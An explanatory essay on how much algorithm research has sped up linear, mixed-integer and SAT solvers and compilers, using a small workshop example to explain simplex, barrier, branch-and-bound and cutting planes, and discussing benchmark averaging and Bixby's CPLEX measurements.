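# How much faster algorithm research has made solvers and compilers, and what that suggests about machine learning

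## What solvers and compilers do, and how a speedup is measured

Solvers and optimizing compilers are two long-established kinds of software that researchers still work to make faster. A solver takes a mathematical problem in a standard format and returns an answer that is guaranteed to be correct. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and an optimizing compiler looks for a translation that runs quickly. Old versions of both often still run on current computers, so researchers can measure how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from faster machines. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) both discuss progress in solvers as background to their estimates of algorithmic progress in AI.

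### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A linear program (LP) is the problem of making a linear cost as small as possible, or a linear profit as large as possible, under linear constraints. Suppose a workshop builds x desks and y wardrobes a week. A desk earns a profit of 5 and takes 4 hours of work; a wardrobe earns 8 and takes 7 hours. The workshop has 28 hours, and its van holds 5 pieces of furniture. The linear program is:

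maximize 5x + 8y
subject to x + y ≤ 5, 4x + 7y ≤ 28, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

The constraints enclose a four-sided region of the plane, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. At one corner the workshop builds nothing. The other three are 5 desks (profit 25), 4 wardrobes (profit 32), and the optimum, 2⅓ desks with 2⅔ wardrobes (profit 33). Industrial LPs can have millions of variables and far too many corners to list, so a solver needs a method that examines very few of them.

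A workshop cannot sell a third of a desk, so x and y may need to be whole numbers. That requirement makes the problem a mixed-integer program (MIP). It is called "mixed" because in general only some of the variables must be whole numbers. In the notation of Berthold's thesis, a MIP minimizes cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b and l ≤ x ≤ u, with x_j a whole number for every j in a chosen set I. If I is empty, the problem is an LP.

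Solving the LP and rounding the solution can miss the best whole-number plan. Here the nearest whole-number plan, 2 desks and 3 wardrobes, needs 29 hours, which is over the limit. Rounding both numbers up breaks both limits, and rounding both down earns only 26. The remaining rounding, 3 desks and 2 wardrobes, is possible and earns 31, but building 4 wardrobes and no desks earns 32. With 50 fractional variables there would be more than a quadrillion roundings to try, and the best plan might still not be among them.

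The LP is still useful for proving that 32 is the best possible profit for a whole-number plan. It shows that no plan can earn more than 33, and that only the fractional plan earns exactly 33. Whole-number plans earn whole-number profits here, so they can earn at most 32. MIP solvers prove optimality in the same way on a larger scale, by closing the gap between the best plan found and a bound that no plan can beat. Some sources define "solver" more loosely; *Operational Research* (2023) includes tools that find near-optimal solutions. In speed comparisons of LP and MIP solvers, timing normally stops when the solver has established optimality to within a small numerical tolerance.

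### Satisfiability

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Solvers usually receive the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Take three:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)

If b were false, the first clause would require a to be true and the second would require a to be false. So b must be true, and the third clause then makes c true. The formula is satisfiable, and a can take either value. Adding a fourth clause, (not b or not c), makes it unsatisfiable.

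Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware designs, among other things, and a wrong answer can have serious consequences. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organizers of the field's yearly contest guard against wrong answers. In the main track, a solver had to print a satisfying assignment or, if it reported that none exists, a proof that a separate program could check. Of 64 submissions, the organizers disqualified six for assignments that did not satisfy the formula and moved four out of the main track for invalid proofs.

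### What a compiler may change

The draft C++ standard, in its chapter *General principles*, requires a compiler to reproduce only the "observable behavior" of a program. The reference page *As-if rule* explains that the same principle applies in C, where a compiler may make any change that preserves this behavior, including the final contents of the files the program writes. Running time is not part of observable behavior, which leaves room for optimization. The compiler can work out a constant expression in advance, move a calculation out of a loop if its result never changes, or delete a calculation whose result the program never uses.

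Some compiler options loosen the constraint. Intel's *Floating-Point Optimizations* (2025) warns that certain transformations change rounding and so produce slightly different numbers. The -Ofast setting in GCC, a free compiler, disregards strict compliance with the standard and is not valid for every correct program. A fair comparison of compilers therefore has to fix the options as well as the versions. Optimization also lengthens compilation and can make a program harder to debug, according to GCC's manual.

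Compilers have less room for improvement than solvers in that they generally keep the programmer's algorithm. A compiler can make the steps of a slow sorting method faster, but the program still uses that method. A new MIP solver can use a different method from its predecessor and skip most of the search.

### Why progress depends on the choice of instances

In 1979 Khachiyan showed that an algorithm can solve every LP in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (Bixby 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*). Nobody has found such a method for SAT. SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every instance (each specific problem a user might submit) would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. MIP is at least as hard, because it can express SAT. For example, if each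 variable must be 0 or 1, the clause (not a or b) becomes the linear constraint (1 − a) + b ≥ 1.

Whether such a method could exist is the P versus NP question, which has been open since 1971 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). AI systems have recently come closer to answering it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP that researchers have long regarded as a warm-up, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

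Progress on MIP and SAT therefore means more speed on the instances that people care about. Researchers choose these instances and collect them in fixed benchmark sets, drawn mostly from real applications. The choice introduces biases in both directions. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) notes that people tend to contribute instances that gave them trouble, while users avoid formulating problems in ways that current solvers cannot handle. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers tune their solvers to the public sets, so part of a measured gain may not carry over to a company's confidential problems. The SAT contest reduces this risk by requiring entrants to submit new instances. In 2020, three quarters of the 400 instances in its main set were new.

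### Old and new software on one machine

The basic experiment is simple. Run an old version and a new version on the same instances and the same computer, and divide the old time by the new. Because the hardware is the same, the ratio is the algorithmic speedup. Running the old version on an old and a new computer gives the hardware speedup. With invented times for one instance:

| | Old machine | New machine |
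|---|---|---|
| Old software | 3,600 s | 360 s |
| New software | 180 s | 12 s |

On the new machine, the algorithmic speedup is 360/12 = 30. The hardware speedup for the old software is 3,600/360 = 10, so the total speedup is 30 × 10 = 300. On the old machine, the algorithmic speedup is only 3,600/180 = 20, and the hardware speedup for the new software is 180/12 = 15. The total is again 300, but the split is different because the new software speeds up more on the new machine than the old software does.

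Most studies test only three of the four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new hardware. Koch and colleagues note that recent solvers, written for 64-bit processors with several cores, will not start on hardware from 2001, while old solvers cannot make full use of new hardware. The algorithmic speedup that such studies report therefore includes some gains from adapting software to new processors. In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested the missing combination for SAT by running new solvers on a computer from 1999.

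Bixby, who founded the company behind the commercial solver CPLEX, did one of the largest experiments of this kind in late 2007. He recompiled twelve CPLEX releases for a set of identical computers and ran each release on 1,892 models, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per run.

Outsiders have a harder time rerunning old solvers. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, tried to repeat results that the academic solver SIP had produced in 1998. Their institute had kept a suitable Sun computer only because it planned to exhibit the machine in a museum, and the computer had no compiler. SIP also needed an old version of CPLEX whose licenses had long expired. A former colleague at IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, rebuilt SIP on a modern machine. On all but three of 59 instances, it searched exactly as many subproblems as in 1998, which is good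 evidence that an old solver searches in essentially the same way on new hardware.

### Averages, time limits and penalties

A solver's speed on a single instance is a poor guide to its overall speed. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch report that when researchers assembled a new MIP benchmark set in 2010, the three leading solvers were nearly equal on average, but on individual instances the fastest could be more than 1,000 times as fast as the slowest. Because results vary this much between instances, a measured speedup depends on the type of average used.

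The arithmetic mean of the ratios is misleading because it depends on which program is the baseline. Suppose program A is ten times faster than B on one instance and ten times slower on another. The mean of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so A appears to be about five times faster. Taking the ratios the other way round makes B appear about five times faster. The textbook chapter *Choosing the Right Mean* recommends the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, which is 1 here in either direction.

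The geometric mean has its own weakness, which is that very short runs can dominate it. An improvement from 1 second to 0.1 counts as much as one from 1,000 seconds to 100. The usual remedy, which *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) traces to Achterberg in 2007, is the shifted geometric mean. It adds a constant s to every time before averaging and subtracts it afterwards:

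SGM = [(t₁ + s) × (t₂ + s) × … × (tₙ + s)]^(1/n) − s

A shift of 10 seconds is common, and *H-PDLP* (2026) and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) both use it. The speedup is the old solver's mean divided by the new solver's.

Some runs never finish, and experimenters have to stop them at a time limit. Consider four invented instances on one machine:

| Instance | Old solver | New solver |
|---|---|---|
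| A | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| B | 90 s | 15 s |
| C | 1,500 s | 50 s |
| D | never finishes | 200 s |

With a limit of one hour, a common rule counts the old solver's time on D as 3,600 seconds. Adding 10 to each of its times gives 11, 100, 1,510 and 3,610. The fourth root of their product is 278.3, and subtracting 10 leaves 268.3 seconds. The same steps give 32.2 seconds for the new solver, so the speedup is 268.3/32.2, or 8.3. The tenfold gain on A hardly affects the result, because adding 10 to both times reduces the ratio to 11/10.1.

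Other rules for averaging runtimes give different speedup factors. One is the penalized average runtime (PAR), an arithmetic mean in which an unsolved instance is counted as taking a multiple of the time limit. PAR-2 uses twice the limit and PAR-10 uses ten times.

| Rule | Old mean | New mean | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGM, only A, B and C | 108.4 s | 14.7 s | 7.4 |
| SGM, limit 10 minutes | 132.2 s | 32.2 s | 4.1 |
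| SGM, limit 1 hour | 268.3 s | 32.2 s | 8.3 |
| SGM, limit 1 day | 605.5 s | 32.2 s | 18.8 |
| PAR-2, limit 1 hour | 2,197.8 s | 66.3 s | 33.2 |
| PAR-10, limit 1 hour | 9,397.8 s | 66.3 s | 141.8 |

Every row compares the same two solvers. With a ten-minute limit, the old solver fails on C as well as D, but each failure counts as only 600 seconds, so the old solver looks better than it should. As the limit gets longer, the time counted for D keeps growing, and so does the speedup factor.

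Leaving out D avoids the arbitrary charge but favors the weaker solver. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch imagine a program that only checks whether setting every variable to zero is a solution, on problems with nothing to minimize. It would solve very few instances, but no solver could beat it on those. Charging the limit understates the old solver's time, because the solver would have needed longer, so the direction of the error is known. With PAR the error can go either way, because the penalty may be longer or shorter than the time the solver would have needed. That is acceptable for ranking contestants, as the SAT contest does with PAR-2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds, but a ratio of two PAR scores is not a speedup in the ordinary sense.

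Koch and colleagues found that such choices could change the speedup factor on real instances by two orders of magnitude. They prefer to report both the speedup on instances that both solvers finish and the share of instances that only the new solver can solve. Here those would be a factor of 7.4 and one instance in four. Reporting both numbers is the most informative of these options, though it makes comparison with older studies harder.

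### From a total factor to a yearly rate

Studies cover different periods, so comparing them requires a common rate. If speed grows by a factor F over T years, the equivalent constant growth per year is

F^(1/T) − 1

Proebsting's law is a 1998 claim that improvements in compilers double program speed every 18 years. With F = 2 and T = 18, the formula gives about 3.9% a year. A doubling every 18 months would be 59% a year and would multiply speed by 4,096 over 18 years.

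A reported speedup can include gains from hardware as well as software. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch estimated that MIP solving became 1.63 times faster each year over 15 years, or about 1,575 times faster in total. That total includes a factor of 30 from faster hardware and a factor of 3 from running on several cores. The remaining factor of 17.5 came from software and amounts to about 21% a year.

An average yearly rate also doesn't show whether progress was steady. A solver that became 16 times faster in one release and then did not improve for the rest of the decade has the same average rate, 32% a year, as one that reached the same speedup steadily. Measurements of the first and last versions may be enough to compare this rate with the growth of research effort (the ratio is usually written r), but researchers also need measurements of the versions in between to find out whether progress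 slowed.

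## Linear programming from 1947 to 2001

In the fall of 1947, nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators spent 120 person-days solving one linear program with 9 constraints and 77 variables. They worked for Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards and used the simplex method, which George Dantzig had invented that year. The problem, posed earlier by the economist George Stigler, was to find the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. According to NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, the optimal diet cost $39.69 a year in 1939 prices, 24 cents less than Stigler's educated guess.

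Computers soon replaced the clerks. *Linear Programming A Historical View* (Bixby, 2022) reports that in 1951 the Bureau's SEAC machine needed 18 hours to solve a problem with 48 equations and 71 variables. By the early 1970s a commercial mainframe code accepted problems with 32,000 constraints. In the mid-1980s, right before the largest measured gains, many people in the field believed that LP software had improved about as much as it ever would, although airlines still had models with fewer than 5,000 constraints that no code could solve.

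### The simplex method step by step

The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints enclose, and no move makes the objective worse. Take the workshop again, with its x desks and y wardrobes. Let s be the number of empty places in the van and t the number of unused hours. Then:

s = 5 − x − y
t = 28 − 4x − 7y
profit = 5x + 8y

The method starts at the corner where x and y are both 0 and the profit is 0. It looks at the profit line to see which variable is worth increasing, a step called pricing. A wardrobe adds 8 and a desk only 5, so it picks y. Next comes the ratio test, which finds how far y can rise before something else goes negative. The van allows 5 wardrobes and the hours allow 28/7 = 4, so y stops at 4 and t falls to 0. The method then rewrites the equations in terms of the two variables that are now zero, x and t:

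y = 4 − (4/7)x − (1/7)t
s = 1 − (3/7)x + (1/7)t
profit = 32 + (3/7)x − (8/7)t

That completes one iteration. The profit line still has a positive coefficient, on x, so the method goes round again. Desks can rise to 7/3 before s reaches 0, and the equations become:

x = 7/3 − (7/3)s + (1/3)t
y = 8/3 + (4/3)s − (1/3)t
profit = 33 − s − t

Because neither s nor t can be negative, the last line gives the optimal earnings, 33, and also proves that no plan can earn more.

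The variables on the left, one for each constraint, form the basis. The simplex method may change the basis many thousands of times to solve an industrial LP, and its running time is the number of these iterations multiplied by the average time for each. Every improvement to the method since 1947 has reduced one of these two factors, sometimes while increasing the other.

### Making each iteration cheaper

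Rewriting every equation, as above, works for problems small enough to solve by hand but is impractical for large ones. According to Fourer's *How Linear Programming Became Practical* (2021), the method has to update about m(n − m) numbers at every iteration for a problem with m constraints and n variables, or 9 million numbers for 1,000 constraints and 10,000 variables. Dantzig's revised simplex method of 1953 leaves the original data unchanged and updates only the inverse of the basis matrix, the square table of coefficients of the basic variables. The inverse has about m² numbers, or 1 million in this example. In the same year, Dantzig and William Orchard-Hays found a way to store the inverse as a product of simple factors, so that each iteration adds a single column of at most 1,000 numbers.

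Most of the coefficients in a large linear program are zero, and a good solver skips them. *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Bixby and Rothberg, 2003) lists a test model with 1,000,000 constraints and 1,685,236 variables but only 3,370,472 nonzero coefficients, an average of two per variable. The inverse of its basis matrix would have a trillion entries if written out in full.

Codes from the 1970s onward therefore used sparse factorization. They factored the basis matrix into two triangular matrices, whose equations a computer can solve one unknown at a time, and chose the order of elimination so that few new nonzeros appeared. Every simplex iteration solves at least two systems of equations involving the basis matrix, one to find how the basic variables respond to the entering variable and one to update the dual variables. Bixby lists much better linear algebra for large sparse models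 among the most important advances around 1990. It reduces the time each iteration takes without changing the number of iterations.

Presolve shrinks the problem before the first iteration. If the workshop's model also contained the limit "at most 10 desks", presolve would delete it, because the van holds at most 5 pieces. If another constraint fixed a variable at 3, presolve would replace the variable with that number. With a smaller model, each iteration takes less computation and the solver usually needs fewer of them. One of the first really successful LP presolvers appeared around 1980 in Whizard, a mainframe code, so this idea too predates the burst of progress.

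### Needing fewer iterations

Dantzig's pricing rule picks the variable with the largest gain per unit, so the choice depends on the units. If the workshop counted desks in pairs, each unit would earn 10 and the rule would start with desks. Steepest-edge pricing compares the gain per unit of distance travelled, counting the change in every variable. One more desk changes x by 1, s by 1 and t by 4, a distance of √18, so the gain is 5/√18 = 1.18. For a wardrobe it is 8/√51 = 1.12. Steepest-edge pricing would therefore start with desks, although both rules take two iterations in this example. The extra arithmetic makes each iteration slower, but on large models it often saves many times more work than it adds, because far fewer iterations are needed.

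Carlton Lemke proposed the dual simplex method in 1954. The ordinary, or primal, method improves a plan that always satisfies the constraints, whereas the dual method repairs a plan that breaks some of them while keeping the profit line free of positive coefficients. Suppose the workshop has found its optimum and then learns that it can sell only 2 wardrobes. The plan with 2⅔ wardrobes now breaks a limit, but the profit line, 33 − s − t, still has no positive coefficients. Only an increase in t reduces y, and raising t to 2 brings y down to 2. The new plan is 3 desks and 2 wardrobes with a profit of 31, and it is optimal after a single iteration.

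MIP solvers add constraints like this all the time, and for decades codes used the dual method almost exclusively for that purpose. It became a general LP method because of one difficult model. In the late 1980s an airline offered to buy computers from Cray if anyone could solve its model for assigning aircraft to flights, which had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. Bixby ran the first version of CPLEX on it for seven hours without finding even a feasible plan. The model was highly degenerate, meaning many constraints met at the same corner, so the primal method kept changing its basis without making progress. Bixby guessed that the dual problem might be less degenerate and tried the dual method, first with Dantzig's pricing rule and later with steepest-edge pricing.

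A later release, CPLEX 3.0, contained all the competing methods. On one HP workstation they took the following times on this model:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex, partial pricing | 27,765 s |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig's pricing | 2,440 s |
| Barrier | 1,400 s |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge pricing | 273 s |

The switch from primal to dual simplex accounts for an 11-fold speedup, and better pricing for a further 9-fold speedup. (Partial pricing, which examines only some of the variables at each iteration, makes iterations faster but often requires more iterations.) Dual simplex with steepest-edge pricing later became the standard choice for many LPs.

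### Going through the interior

The barrier row in the table belongs to a different family of algorithms. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method that runs in polynomial time, as Khachiyan's had, but was also fast enough to be useful. It travels through the inside of the region instead of along its edges. Researchers soon connected it with older work on logarithmic barriers, and the codes that resulted are easiest to explain in those terms. For the workshop, a barrier method maximizes

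5x + 8y + μ(log x + log y + log s + log t)

The logarithms fall toward minus infinity as any variable approaches zero, so the best point stays away from the boundary. With μ = 1, the best point is about 1.56 desks and 2.95 wardrobes, for a profit of 31.4. With μ = 0.1, it is 2.15 desks and 2.76 wardrobes, for a profit of 32.8. As μ shrinks toward zero, the point approaches the true optimum, and the algorithm takes about one step for each new value of μ.

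Barrier methods need very few iterations, but each takes a lot of computation because it solves a large system of equations involving every variable. A 1989 log shows this trade-off on a crew-scheduling LP that American Airlines had released, with 837 constraints and nearly 13 million variables. A team that included Bixby solved it on a Cray supercomputer by working on a growing subset of the variables. The barrier code never needed more than 33 iterations on subsets of up to 45,083 variables. The primal simplex code, which the team used to finish the solve, took 648 iterations on a subset of only 6,825. An average iteration took about 1.4 seconds in the 45,083-variable barrier run and about 0.02 seconds in the 6,825-variable simplex run, though some of that gap may reflect the difference in problem size.

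When an LP has several optimal solutions, a barrier method tends to stop between them. Commercial codes therefore add a crossover, a series of simplex-like steps that move to a corner and produce a basis. MIP solvers need that basis to restart quickly after they add a constraint.

Later work on barrier codes made each iteration faster. In the early to mid-1990s, the computer maker SGI and the CPLEX team built a barrier solver about 40 times as fast as OSL, IBM's rival code. When American Airlines and US Air considered a merger, OSL took 3 to 4 hours to evaluate the combined fleet, and the new solver took 5 minutes. A better ordering of the equations contributed a factor of 3 to 4 to the speedup, running eight processors in parallel a factor of 4 to 5, and SGI's latest hardware another 3 to 4. So a good part of what customers saw as a better solver was due to a better computer.

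Researchers disagreed about whether barrier methods had overtaken the simplex method. *Commentary—Progress in Linear Programming* calls barrier methods indispensable for large problems but argues that published results overstated their lead. The competition seems to have helped both sides, since Karmarkar's paper also revived interest in simplex codes. Bixby recalls that the simplex codes "unexpectedly kept pace".

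### Bixby's measurements

*The Age of Optimization*, a 1994 article, judged that the previous decade's advances in algorithms had been as important as those in computers. *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (Bixby 2002), an invited paper for the fiftieth anniversary of the journal *Operations Research*, concluded that machines and algorithms had each become three orders of magnitude faster, a conclusion that Koch and colleagues quote. The combined speedup was a factor of a million, enough to reduce a year of computing to about 30 seconds.

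The codes were successive versions of CPLEX, from 1988 on, and the machines ranged from the workstations of the late 1980s to the PCs of the early 2000s. No single test could span the whole period, so Bixby chained several together. The largest test used 680 real LPs. For each comparison, he ran two methods on every model, with a limit of four days per run, and took the geometric mean of the 680 ratios of running times. Among the test models that Bixby and Rothberg list, the largest has 10.8 million constraints and 19.9 million variables.

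Their slides give the results behind the rounded conclusion. Between 1988 and 2002, algorithms became 2,360 times faster and machines became 800 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1.9 million times. When Bixby updated the study in 2004, the factors had grown to 3,300 for algorithms and 1,600 for machines, for a combined 5.3 million.

The algorithmic figure compares the primal simplex method of 1988 with the best of three modern methods: primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier. Bixby ran all three on each model and counted only the fastest, much as a virtual best solver does. He acknowledged that whether this was legitimate was debatable. A user can get the same result by running all three in parallel on separate processors, but will often do worse by running only one.

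In the same tests, the best of the three methods was 7.5 times faster than the modern primal simplex method. Dividing 2,360 by 7.5 gives about 315, which is roughly the speedup in the primal method itself. The dual method was 2.6 times faster than the primal on average, so a user who always chose dual simplex would have gained a factor of about 820. Barrier was only 1.2 times faster than the better of the two simplex methods. Most of the gain therefore came from improving the linear algebra, pricing and presolve in implementations of a method invented in 1947, and the newer methods added the remaining factor of 7.5.

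The choice of starting point may also inflate the total. CPLEX grew out of a classroom code that Bixby began writing in 1983, when LP codes for personal computers were far behind those for mainframes. Bixby describes a comparison from that period in which the PC code LINDO was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe code MPSX/370. The mainframe was roughly 15 times faster than the PC, so the software accounted for a factor of about 11. If the first CPLEX was similarly behind, some of its later improvement was catching up with what the mainframe codes could already do. Catching up cannot explain most of the improvement, though, because a gap of 11 would still leave a factor of more than 200, and even the mainframe codes had trouble with fairly small airline models.

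By the end of the 1990s, the gains on typical models had become much smaller. Citing Bixby's study, Koch and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of only 2.3 times between 1997 and 2001, measured on 677 instances. That is about 23% a year, compared with 74% a year for 1988 to 2002 as a whole. Nearly all of the thousandfold gain must therefore have come before 1997.

Models with more than 500,000 rows (constraints) were an exception, with a speedup of over 20, probably because many small models could already be solved in seconds, while techniques that skip zeros save more as a model grows. This gain barely shows in the overall mean. Bixby and Rothberg's partial list of test models has only eleven of that size. If the 677 instances included about as many, a twentyfold speedup on all of them would have raised the mean by only 5%. Progress in those four years was rapid for a company whose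 planning model had a million constraints, but modest for most other users.

### The figure of 43 million

A better-known figure comes from a 2010 report by the US president's science and technology advisers, which argued that in many areas better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors. In a passage that Cook reproduces on his blog, the report cites an example from Martin Grötschel, a German expert in optimization. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. That is 43 million times faster, with processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms multiplying that by 43,000.

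The figure almost certainly goes back to an experiment that Bixby ran in late 2002. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and he solved it with old and new versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The 1988 version started in Houston on November 13. Bixby's slides follow its progress by date and by the city he had reached: 8 days in Berlin, 15 in Dagstuhl, 19 in Amsterdam, 23 back in Houston. It finished after 29.8 days. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, sets out the comparison with later versions, to which the earlier slides add one for 2002:

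| CPLEX version | Time | Speedup since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2002 | 86.7 s | 29,700 |
| 2003 | 59.1 s | 43,500 |

The factor of 43,000 was thus measured, but the figure of 82 years seems to come from multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000. Nobody timed the model on a computer from 1988, which would probably not have had enough memory to hold it.

The example overstates typical progress in LP. Its algorithmic speedup is 18 times the average that Bixby measured for 1988 to 2002, and 13 times the average for the period to 2004. Between 1997 and 2002, this model became 62 times faster to solve, while the typical model became little more than twice as fast.

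A model can only show such a large speedup if the old code was extremely slow on it. If the old code took an hour, the new code would have to finish in 0.08 seconds, and just reading in the data could take longer than that. Anyone looking for an impressive example will therefore end up with a large model that the old code handled badly.

Results from a single model can also mislead about which method is faster. On the airline's fleet model, dual simplex was about 100 times faster than primal simplex. On a crew-scheduling LP that Bixby reported in 2022, with 837 constraints and 1.3 million variables, dual simplex took more than four times as long as primal simplex (416 seconds against 93). Dantzig's primal simplex also produced the 59.1-second solution of the production-planning model, although by then it was rarely the fastest of the three methods.

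The advisers' report did present the case as "just one example", and the average over 680 models still shows an algorithmic speedup by a factor of 2,360, about three times the gain from hardware over the same years. The claim that algorithms contributed *more* than machines is less certain, because it depends on counting the fastest of three methods for each model. With dual simplex alone, algorithms and hardware each contributed a factor of roughly 800. With primal simplex alone, faster machines contributed more than twice as much as better software.

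## Mixed-integer programming from 1991 to 2012

A MIP solver works by solving LPs, often many thousands for a single instance, so the faster LP codes of the 1990s made MIP solvers faster too. MIP solvers also came to need far fewer LPs. Bixby estimates that on constant hardware CPLEX became more than 29,000 times faster on MIPs between 1991 and 2007, compared with 3,300 times on LPs between 1988 and 2004. Lodi (2009), in *MIP Computation*, compared CPLEX versions from 1991 and 2007 and found a speedup of only 67.9 times. The two MIP figures differ because of how each study handled instances that the older versions could not solve.

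### Branch and bound

Recall that the workshop earns 5x + 8y from x desks and y wardrobes, with limits of x + y ≤ 5 for the van and 4x + 7y ≤ 28 for working hours. Branch and bound, which Land and Doig published in 1960, first solves the LP without the whole-number requirement. The best LP plan has 2⅔ wardrobes, so the method splits the problem in two, adding the limit y ≤ 2 on one side and y ≥ 3 on the other. Every whole-number plan satisfies one of these limits, but the fractional optimum satisfies neither. The method then treats each subproblem, or node, in the same way:

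| Node | Added limits | Best LP plan (x, y) | Profit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2⅓, 2⅔ | 33 | split on y |
| 2 | y ≤ 2 | 3, 2 | 31 | whole-number plan |
| 3 | y ≥ 3 | 1¾, 3 | 32.75 | split on x |
| 4 | y ≥ 3, x ≤ 1 | 1, 3³⁄₇ | 32.43 | split on y |
| 5 | y ≥ 3, x ≥ 2 | none | – | impossible |
| 6 | y = 3, x ≤ 1 | 1, 3 | 29 | worse than node 2 |
| 7 | y ≥ 4, x ≤ 1 | 0, 4 | 32 | best plan |

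The LP profit at a node is an upper bound on the profit of every plan below it in the tree. If that bound is no higher than the profit of the best whole-number plan found so far, the solver discards the node.

A new node usually takes little time, because it differs from its parent by a single limit and the dual simplex method can restart from the parent's basis. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) reports that the restart often takes fewer than ten iterations, whereas the first LP takes thousands. Bixby describes one exception, a scheduling model with 157,323 constraints whose first LP took 18 hours. The solver needed 1,710 nodes and 92 days to find any whole-number plan.

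When a solver discards a node, it also avoids exploring all the nodes below it. If every node splits in two and the tree has 30 levels below the root, a node at level 10 has about two million nodes beneath it. A solver can therefore do a lot of extra computation near the top of the tree and still save time overall.

The same arithmetic may explain why hard instances gain most from better methods. Suppose a new technique makes every tree a third shallower. A tree with 9 levels shrinks to 6 and has about 8 times fewer nodes, while a tree with 30 levels shrinks to 20 and has about 1,000 times fewer. Doubling the speed of each LP only halves the total time in both cases.

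### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the current LP optimum breaks. To find one for the workshop, add two thirds of the van limit to one third of the hours limit:

⅔(x + y) + ⅓(4x + 7y) ≤ ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 28
2x + 3y ≤ 12⅔

If x and y are whole numbers, 2x + 3y is also a whole number, and it can be at most 12. The constraint 2x + 3y ≤ 12 therefore keeps every whole-number plan but excludes the LP optimum, where 2x + 3y equals 12⅔. With this constraint added, the best LP plan is 4 wardrobes and no desks, for a profit of 32. That plan has only whole numbers, so the tree shrinks from seven nodes to one.

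The multipliers ⅔ and ⅓ come from a rule that Gomory developed in the late 1950s. The simplex method ends with the equation y = 8/3 + (4/3)s − (1/3)t, where s is the number of empty places in the van and t the number of unused hours. Moving s and t to the left side gives them the coefficients −4/3 and 1/3. Rounding these down gives −2 and 0, and the multipliers are the amounts by which rounding lowered the coefficients.

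Industrial models usually need many cuts. Bixby shows two logs for a supply-chain model:

| | CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | CPLEX 11.0 (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 489,870 | 12 |
| Simplex iterations | 7,885,711 | 2,906 |
| Time | 3,466 s | 0.63 s |

The newer version added 215 cuts of four kinds, though other improvements also contributed. It used about 242 simplex iterations per node instead of 16, but it needed 41,000 times fewer nodes. The planners had turned to this model, which fixed part of the schedule, only because they could not get good solutions to the full one. Solvers later handled the full model in about 100 seconds and improved the result by 20%.

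### Presolve, heuristics and branching rules

In a MIP, presolve can tighten the LP as well as shrink it. Suppose a warehouse can send up to 10 pallets to each of three shops, and y is 1 if the company opens the warehouse and 0 if not. A modeler might write x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 30y, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the numbers of pallets sent to each shop. If the first shop needs 10 pallets and the others need none, the LP can set y to ⅓ and include only a third of the cost of opening. Presolve can add x₁ ≤ 10y, x₂ ≤ 10y and x₃ ≤ 10y. The allowed whole-number plans stay the same, but the LP now has to set y to 1 and include the full cost.

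Sometimes branch and bound cannot finish without presolve. One of Bixby's customers had a model with only 44 constraints and 51 variables. After 1.4 days and 32 million nodes, neither the best plan nor the bound had changed since the start. Bixby simplifies the problem to maximizing x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y can be any whole numbers, including negative ones. The LP bound is ½, and branching can push one variable up and the other down forever without lowering the bound. Presolve can divide the constraint by 2 and round the right side down, which gives x + y ≤ 0 and solves the problem immediately.

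Heuristics are quick methods for finding good whole-number plans, but they do not guarantee the best one. They help because the solver can discard more nodes once it has a good plan to compare them with. Suppose a heuristic finds the plan of 4 wardrobes at the start. Whole-number plans earn whole-number profits, so no plan below node 3, where the bound is 32.75, can earn more than 32. The solver discards node 3, and the tree ends after three nodes instead of seven. CPLEX had 12 built-in heuristics, which it tried at the root and retried later depending on their success.

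The solver also needs a rule for choosing which fractional variable to split on. In the workshop, splitting on desks first produces nine nodes instead of seven. Strong branching, which dates from the 1990s, tests each candidate by solving the LPs on both sides of the split. Splitting on wardrobes gives profits of 31 and 32.75, and splitting on desks gives 31 and 32.86. Strong branching therefore selects wardrobes, which lower the bound further. It gives the smallest trees, but solving all the trial LPs takes time.

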